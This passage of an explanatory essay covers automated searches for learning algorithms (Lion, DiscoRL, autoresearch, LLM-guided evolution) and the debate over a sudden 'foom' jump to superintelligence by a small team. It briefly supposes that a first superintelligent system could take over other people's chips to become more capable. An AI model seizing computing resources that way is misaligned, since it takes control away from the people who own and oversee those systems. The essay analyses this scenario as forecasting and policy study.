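Here sign(*c*) is 1 if *c* is positive and −1 if it is negative, *η* is the learning rate, and *λ* sets how fast weights shrink. Apart from the shrinking, every weight moves by the same amount, whether its gradient is 0.001 or 50. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one average per weight instead of two.

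The search didn't have to change AdamW much. AdamW divides *m* by the square root of an average of *g*², while the evolved program divided *m* by the square root of *m*², which leaves only the sign of *m*. People had already designed sign-based optimizers. About 70% of the statements in the evolved programs had no effect, and the researchers removed these automatically. They then deleted three more functions that made no useful difference and merged the two averages into one, so the rule that other people use is partly human work.

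In Chen and colleagues' tests, Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points and cut the compute needed to pretrain one by up to a factor of five. An image generator reached the same quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On small language datasets, Lion trained models up to twice as fast. But in the largest language test, with up to 7.5 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, it did not lower the loss compared with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The 7.5-billion-weight model's average score on language-understanding tasks rose only from 61.3 with Adafactor to 61.7 with Lion.

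Later tests of Lion were less favourable. *Adam-mini* (2024) reports that Lion did worse than AdamW on language models with 20 million and 125 million weights, even when tuned as Lion's creators advised. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes a comparison by the inventors of a rival optimizer, in which AdamW did slightly better than Lion at 355 million weights. The paper suggests that people tend to tune their own methods best, which may also have favoured Lion in its original results.

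Lion can also be sensitive to its training settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested it on a model with 520 million weights, where it reached a loss of 3.27 with good settings. Shortening the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises, from 2,000 steps to 500 left the loss at 7.6, which means the run failed. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) confirms one of the original findings, that Lion gains from processing more text in each step. Lion is therefore a useful alternative to Adam in some cases, but its advantage for language models is doubtful.

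### Rules stored in a network's weights

A learning rule can also be a neural network. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient, a network that takes an agent's recent rewards, action probabilities and predictions, and outputs how the agent should change. An inner loop trains agents with this rule, while an outer loop uses gradients to adjust the rule so that the agents earn more reward.

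The researchers did not specify what the agents should predict. The rule learned to train agents to make useful predictions and to use later predictions as targets for earlier ones, much as DQN does. They trained the rule only on toy environments, but it could also train agents to play Atari games, though not as well as the best human-designed algorithms.

DeepMind scaled up this approach in DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. They trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and it beat all existing reinforcement learning rules on those games. Disco57 also performed well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games outside its training set, which is better evidence of generality. Adding those collections to the training set produced Disco103, which the researchers tested on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules improved as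 the number and variety of training environments grew.

Disco103 did less well in some independent tests. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used it to train small networks on six tasks for 4 million steps each. Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert, 874 to 409, and narrowly on Seaquest, but lost on the other four. This was a hard test of transfer, because the agents received short lists of numbers instead of images and had far less training than DeepMind's. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) ran a Breakout experiment in which the controls were reversed partway through training. Agents using DiscoRL's rule ended with an average score of 8.8, compared with 5.2 and 5.3 for two standard algorithms.

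Results with several agents are mixed. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) found that in a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with a standard algorithm scored 18.5 with their usual partner but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation test, Disco103's team improved, but the partner's progress hid a decline in the agent Disco103 was training, which became slightly worse when paired with its original partner.

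A short script can load Disco103's weights and train a new agent with them. The rule itself is in the weights rather than the script, and nobody can read those numbers as an algorithm.

People can sometimes turn a learned rule into a formula. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, mention one case in which researchers did so by hand. In their experiments, automatic conversion worked poorly for rules with many inputs or with a memory of earlier steps. DiscoRL has such a memory. If researchers found a general learner with the kind of search that produced DiscoRL, the search program might be short while the learning algorithm had no short readable form.

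### Language models as a source of candidates

Language models make program search practical when each program takes a lot of computation to test. According to Goldie and colleagues, the search that produced Lion evaluated about 30,000 programs in a single run, while searches guided by language models usually evaluate tens. They found that a language model could discover good reinforcement learning algorithms with few tests, as long as it started from a good one.

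DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, combines language models with evolution. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *RLDiscover* that AlphaEvolve extended this approach to larger programs than earlier systems handled. It made one important kernel for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, but neither result changes how a model learns.

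Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, lets an agent change the learning algorithm. Garry's List reports that the agent can freely edit one file of about 630 lines, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The agent makes a change, trains a small model for about five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that together these improvements also helped a larger model, reducing the time it took to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

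In one logged session, the agent kept 15 improvements from 83 experiments. For example, it halved the amount of text per step, doubled one learning rate and shortened the range of attention in some layers. Most of the improvements were changes to settings, and none introduced a new kind of learning.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had language models write complete update rules. They banned several standard mechanisms, including DQN's method of training predictions on later predictions, to encourage more originality. They trained each candidate 25 times, five times on each of five tasks. Ten generations took about 300 hours on four chips.

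GPT-5.2's best rules scored 0.65 to 0.69, and Claude 4.5 Opus's scored 0.37 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best expected performance. After further tuning, the best rules were competitive with standard algorithms on several tasks. However, the score used the best point in each training run, so a rule could score well even if its agent later got worse. The rules' competitive performance without the usual mechanisms suggests that learning rules other than the familiar ones can work, but it isn't yet a reason to switch to them.

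*RLDiscover*, from October 2026, shows how much the starting point matters. Li and colleagues divided a reinforcement learning program into five parts. A language model first changed one part at a time, then several together. The system improved all 26 combinations of task and algorithm they tested. For an algorithm called SAC, the median gain was 39.8% over the researchers' own version. When they started from strong open-source versions on nine of the tasks, the median gain fell to 2.6%. On one task, simulated running, the system raised the score of their SAC version from 5,094 to 9,054, but an open-source version scored 11,002 before the system changed it.

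The separate searches often reached similar solutions. In 16 of 17 SAC tasks, the winning program used a loss that limits the effect of unusually large errors. People already knew of such losses, but the agreement is decent evidence that SAC should use one.

### How a search can mislead

Tricks that work on small tasks can fail on large ones. Each test in the Lion search took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses were sometimes more than 10,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues found that a search's score could keep rising while its programs got worse on a task 500 times larger, and in half of 50 searches this happened early. They therefore tested promising programs on tasks ten times larger, then 100 times larger, and dropped those that failed. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another search that arrived at sign-based updates, which supports Lion's main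 idea. However, that search used runs of only 500 steps, and the paper cautions that some of its settings may suit only short runs.

Holding back some tasks helps only if their scores don't influence the search. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates algorithm-discovery problems that have hidden test tasks. In one experiment, an automatic system improved the instructions it gave to a language model, and the new instructions included a score from a hidden game, Asterix. A fair test then needs new games.

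Luck is another problem, especially in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues ran one evolved program three times on a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, and it scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. A single test could have made it look like a failure or a breakthrough. Keeping the highest score out of hundreds of noisy tests also favours lucky programs, so researchers need to test the winner again to measure how well it performs.

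The search language may already contain much of the answer:

| Search | What people supplied | What the search added |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero, photographs | Basic mathematics and the division into three functions | A small classifier built from known ideas |
| Curiosity algorithms | Neural networks and other large building blocks | Two new combinations |
| Lion | AdamW and 45 functions | A simpler update, which people then tidied |
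| DiscoRL | The rule network's design and 103 games | The network's weights |
| Autoresearch | A complete training program | About 20 small changes |

The results are still usable, but a search that starts from AdamW is weak evidence that a computer could have found AdamW. The problem is harder to spot with language models, because their training data probably describes most published learning algorithms.

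Reports of savings also tend to leave out the compute used in the search. The search that found Lion took about 3,000 chip-days. If an optimizer found with that much compute saves 10%, developers have to use it on training runs that would otherwise take 30,000 chip-days to recover the compute spent on the search. DiscoRL's search used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, according to Gaspard. A full account would also include failed searches, the experiments used to design the search and a share of the compute used to train any language model involved.

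Li and colleagues show that careful testing can reduce the computation a search needs. Fully testing 230 candidates would have taken about 1,330 chip-hours per search. They gave every candidate a short run, gave promising ones longer runs and fully tested only five, which took about 87 chip-hours. Short runs may eliminate a candidate that starts slowly but would have performed best in the end.

Gaspard tried to reduce the work of making training games. He replaced human-designed games with 16 random neural networks that determined what happened after each action and how much reward it earned. A learning rule trained on these networks did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, but DQN still beat it on the six designed by people.

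### Has any search found another transformer?

No published search has found anything as important as the transformer. The most ambitious result is DiscoRL, which replaced a central part of reinforcement learning and beat human designs on a major benchmark. But its successes are in games, and nobody has shown that it improves the training of large language models. Lion's best reported results cut training compute by a factor of two to five, and later tests cast doubt on its gains for language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers saved far more compute at the scale of 2023 models. Companies may have found better algorithms that they haven't published.

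The bits argument suggests why evolution by small random changes would have been unlikely to find the transformer. Attention takes more than a dozen lines in microgpt. At ten bytes of compressed code per line, that is about 1,000 bits, and most of those lines do nothing useful until the others are in place. For instance, calculating queries is pointless without keys to compare them with. A richer language would make the code shorter, but only if someone had already chosen the right building blocks.

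Language models can get past this obstacle because they can write a dozen coherent lines at once. In these searches, they still mostly produce variations on known methods, partly because the searches reward quick improvements to programs that already work well. A new design has to compete against an old one whose settings people have spent years tuning, and it may need many tests of its own before it performs better.

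Tests that use little compute wouldn't necessarily rule out an idea of this size, since the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already clear in Gundlach and colleagues' small models. But that transformer had been improved over years, and the first working version of a new idea would not have been.

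## Whether short code would let a small team make a sudden jump

Suppose somebody does find an idea as important as the transformer. Some people expect a small group to find it, and expect the group's program to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within months or even days. They often call this kind of jump "foom", and short code is one of their reasons for expecting it. The whole argument has five premises:

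1. The core code of a general AI is short.
2. Only a few of its ideas are still missing.
3. Those ideas achieve little until someone combines them.
4. Training the finished system takes little compute and data.
5. Rivals cannot copy the system quickly.

The first premise could be true even if all the others were false. A 10,000-line program could still lack 200 separate tricks of ten lines each. Each trick could help on its own, as most of the small edits to the transformer did. AIXI-tl has very short code, but no computer could run it at a useful size. Short code also makes a lead harder to keep, because a short file is easier to copy than a long one.

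A sudden jump doesn't require short code either. A small team with good coding agents could write a long program quickly if it knew what the program had to do.

### Architecture or accumulated content

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument that began in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a better architecture could put one project far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components, which many companies would build and sell to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans seem to owe a lot to an improvement on the chimpanzee's brain. Hanson answered that this looked like a one-time gain that had allowed people to accumulate culture.

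In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) claimed that AlphaGo Zero was new evidence for his side. AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, became superhuman at Go after three days of playing against itself, without human games, hand-designed features or any of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. It had a simpler design than earlier versions and played better. Yudkowsky also noted that in about two years Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any AI improving itself. He accepted that Go is a closed game that suits self-play, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

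Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He doubted that one more tool would complete the set and let its discoverers overtake the rest of the world. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

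One reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if AI systems kept gaining abilities for years without becoming more complex. That is roughly what has happened with the core code. The well-known changes to the transformer since 2017 add up to about a hundred lines, while the systems have gone from translating sentences to writing software. Hanson's timeline of centuries now looks far too long.

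But the content he stressed turned out to matter a great deal, in the form of training text and practice tasks, many of which AI companies buy from specialised suppliers. Also, no single project has left the others far behind. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that could still change his mind, including examples of big, sudden innovations that greatly improve a system and important differences in design between human and other primate brains.

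In a question on an online forum in 2020, a user suggested that a sudden jump would be more likely if 500 lines of Python were enough for the seed of a general AI, because such a short program leaves little room for many small improvements. If the seed took gigabytes of code, the user argued, progress would come in smaller pieces. The nanoGPT speedrun is evidence against the claim about short programs, because a fairly short program left room for dozens of small improvements.

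According to one answer to the question, progress could be fast or slow whether most of a system's complexity is in its architecture or in its learned content. In the first case, the system might do nothing until its last part is in place, or it might improve with each part. In the second, it might absorb 50 million books in a day, or it might need the fastest supercomputers just to run. The measure proposed in that answer is how many hours programmers must spend on each new subject. By that measure, today's models are in between, since one program learns many subjects but companies still pay for tasks in each.

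### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes makes a detailed case for a sudden jump. He describes the human cortex as a learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Programmers could turn a correct and complete theory into a program with the abilities of the cortex, but the existing simulations are toys. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that no one has found yet.

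He thinks language models don't have this core and never will, and that companies make up for it with huge amounts of compute and labour. If they wanted a language model to run a restaurant, they might collect thousands of files from successful restaurants or build a simulated one for practice, while a person can learn the job without either.

The brain is good evidence that some compact learning algorithm can do what people do, but weaker evidence about how much compute a computer would need to run it. Byrnes guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed nanochat reached, ten H100s would take 46 days to do that much calculation and cost about $33,000 to rent. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card could do the training over many months, though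 he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

One commenter objected that a gaming card doesn't have enough memory. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each needs one 8-bit number, they fill 100 terabytes, and a top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. Even a hundredth as many connections at two bits each would take 250 gigabytes. The objection assumes that a weight in an artificial network does about the same work as a connection in the brain, which nobody has established. But it shows that Byrnes's argument depends on an algorithm that uses memory far more efficiently than a direct copy of the brain would.

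Byrnes bases his estimate of the remaining work on a contrast between language models and brain-like systems. Language models imitate human text, which gives them many abilities early but, he argues, makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, so it would look useless for a long time. By the time it could do valuable work that language models can't, it would already have nearly everything it needed. Byrnes compares such a system to children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says a language model trained on text without grammar would not create one.

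From that point, developers could give the system more neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would allow impressive results but then take hundreds of person-years to overcome. If developers did get stuck, he expects them to find the brain's remaining tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers. He therefore estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, over zero to two years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. At the low end, one training run might produce the first impressive results and reach superintelligence in the same week.

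This jump doesn't require AI to improve itself. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improvement.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that also has a fast takeoff, assumes that improvement is very difficult but that AIs doing the research supply millions of person-years of effort. Byrnes reaches a similar speed by assuming that improvement is easy and the effort is ordinary. He expects the system to pass human ability while its developers are still testing it, so the public might never use a weaker version.

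### Would a weaker version come first?

The usual reply comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make it first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already change the world enormously. He expected world output to double over four years before it doubled in one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so on his view people would notice well before the fastest period began.

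Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that a system with 19 of 20 necessary ideas needn't have 95% of the ability. He thought chimpanzees had at least 95% of the human brain's design, but they don't get 10% of the way to the moon. No earlier currency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions as Bitcoin. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but was still useless as a source of power.

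On chimpanzees, Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build things like reactors, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. This is a good reason to expect smoother progress from developers than from evolution. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a fairly small change in design can bring ability in many subjects at once.

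Byrnes attributes a related argument to Christiano, that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in potentially very profitable technologies. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and a baseball bat with a new shape. These are weak comparisons, because nobody had spent billions of dollars a year trying to improve suitcases. Nuclear chain reactions are a better comparison, though he concedes they required advances in physics first.

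Yudkowsky and Christiano also forecast whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky on how fast an ability can arrive. But DeepMind had reached the silver standard a year earlier, so a slightly worse version came first, and both companies were large.

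### Greenblatt's objections and Byrnes's answers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more specific case in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient, so the first ones to work will run on very large clusters. He thinks somebody will use far more compute to train a system that automates much of AI research, and will do so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, which would spread the gains over time.

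Greenblatt doubted that a simple core would be quick to perfect. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they still took many years of research. He also questioned what AlphaZero and related programs show. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to slightly above the best. By hour 40, it had used less than three times as much compute as it had by hour 15. Greenblatt thought figures from a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and estimated that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman player would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

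That range is a problem for a team already spending all it can afford. If Byrnes is right about compute, the range would hardly matter, because 300 times $33,000 is about $10 million. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how efficient the first working version would be.

Another commenter argued that natural selection builds brains through small changes that are each useful, so if the cortex depends on 20 innovations, a program with a few of them should already do something. Byrnes answered that it might, but that language models could do the same things better, so few people would notice until the program was almost complete. Someone else pointed out that engineers copying a finished design may not add the parts in the order they evolved. A copied steam engine, for example, might not run until the last part is in.

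Byrnes also rejected the idea of mixing in imitation. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means, which helps her learn. A module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way. He suggested that language models are to the next kind of AI roughly what older Go programs were to AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that, if this comparison holds, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new method arrived, which is quite different from Byrnes's scenario.

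| Question | Byrnes | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the first powerful system | One gaming card to about ten H100s | A much bigger cluster |
| Role of language models | Research tools | Probably the main route, or part of a mixture |
| Time taken by the jump | 0 to 2 years | About 6 months to a few years, possibly a decade |

Their time ranges overlap, so they disagree more about who would make the jump and what it would cost. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. Byrnes's scenario allows up to two years, so that 3% isn't an estimate of how likely Byrnes is to be right. Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress.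 He thought people working on AI safety tended to underrate that possibility.

### Byrnes's position after 2026

In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a simple idea could remain undiscovered. Nobody had proved this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and he wasn't sure that billions of dollars would have produced a proof. He said a proof could turn out to be elegant even if it took an enormous effort to find.

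Mathematicians found a proof in November 2026, with the help of AI. Byrnes's logical point still holds, because people failed to solve the problem for 167 years even though a proof existed. But the problem is now a poor example of something that money might not solve. Companies had spent billions on general AI systems, which turned out to be useful for problems that no company had singled out when the spending began.

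The proof is harder to reconcile with another of his predictions, that language models would help researchers as PyTorch and Google do without becoming anything like autonomous researchers. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing many research tasks without help, and Claude Fable 5 had run its own experiments for days in the speedrun's optimizer track. Both results go well beyond what a search engine does, though neither shows that a model can invent a new kind of learning.

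Byrnes has adjusted his position somewhat. In a February 2026 interview he said he would probably have been surprised by how much language models could do, if he had been forced to guess beforehand. He had also stopped saying they would "plateau", because chess engines keep improving at chess without becoming general. He still thought the models struggled more the further they got from their training data. The Riemann proof counts against a strong version of that claim, because nobody had written a proof for a model to learn from.

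Byrnes has another argument, which the proof hardly affects. He expects a language model that keeps training on its own conclusions to lock in its mistakes, build on them and gradually get worse. This is easiest to prevent in mathematics, where programs can check proofs, but businesses and most sciences have no such checker. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that experiments and human reviewers could do the checking, which is plausible, but they would be slower.

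In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* defending his estimate of the remaining work. He argued that, to the extent that language models needed a long series of improvements, it was because they depend on data and compute, so a brain-like system wouldn't need a similar series. No one can check this until someone builds such a system. We can also learn little from the absence of a jump so far, because his forecast is 5 to 25 years.

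Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care if language models found the new method, because his concern is what happens afterwards. But such a discovery would matter for the claim about small teams, because the companies with the most agents and chips could try the most ideas and would therefore be most likely to find the method.

### Who has made the advances so far

Small groups have repeatedly found important ideas with little compute. Three people at the University of Toronto built the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and trained it on two gaming graphics cards. Eight people, most of them at Google, wrote the paper that introduced the transformer in 2017. Their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips. The Muon optimizer came out of a contest in which each run took less than an hour.

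These cases support Byrnes's view of who can find an idea, but none became a sudden jump. The first transformer translated sentences somewhat better than other systems, and turning it into a general assistant took years of larger training runs. Correcting the data rule took a series of big models. AlphaGo Zero came closer to a jump, but only in one game. It could play on four specialised chips, but training AlphaZero took thousands.

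Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress by October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment.

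The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. AI might be keeping progress steady as new improvements get harder to find, or its contribution might have grown since the October figures. The October report deserves more weight for now because it compared progress with a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu didn't say in the interview how much faster progress had become.

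Neither statement supports the idea that a small team could make a sudden jump. If AI does speed up its own development in this way, the effect should be greatest for groups that already have thousands of chips to run the agents and test their ideas.

### Easy to write and easy to copy

Carmack's tens of thousands of lines of code would compress to a file small enough to email, unlike the weights of a large model. A thief who stole only the code would normally still need the data and a large cluster to use it. If training cost $33,000, the code would be nearly all the thief needed. The premise that training takes little compute therefore makes it harder to believe the premise that rivals can't copy the system.

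Secrecy would also fail if someone else had the same idea. Byrnes thinks researchers will work toward brain-like AI by experimenting with small models and publishing their results. If he is right, rivals would have read most of the same papers as the winning team. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once they knew how.

How much a small team's head start matters depends on how long copying takes compared with the jump. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained how it had trained it. A four-month lead would be decisive if the jump took a few weeks, but not if it took two years. Byrnes expects the first system to have further advantages, since it could take over other people's chips and use them to become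 more capable. That depends on what a superintelligence could do to the world's computers, which we can't infer from the length of its code.

Publishing the algorithm might spread the ability among many groups, so no single team would have a large lead. It would also leave nobody able to slow down. Byrnes thinks the only realistic way to make the jump more gradual is for one group to keep the algorithm secret, get well ahead and use its lead for testing. He expects that to gain months at most.

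This affects laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The training run Byrnes imagines would use 2 × 10²² FLOP, a five-hundredth of that. Regulators could lower the limit to that level, but they would have to watch everyone who can spend $33,000 renting chips. Byrnes considers it hopeless to regulate research on small models, and points out that American export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop its spread before courts struck them down.

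If Greenblatt is right that the first version will need a big cluster, a compute limit could cover it, but the limit would work for only a few years. Suppose the first system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, the rate in Ho's 2024 study. The compute needed for the same abilities would fall below the European limit after a little over two years and reach Byrnes's level after about eight. At sixfold a year, those periods shrink to about 15 months and just under five years. Governments could use the time to require tests of what models can do, whatever their training compute, and to make developers protect their code as carefully as their weights.
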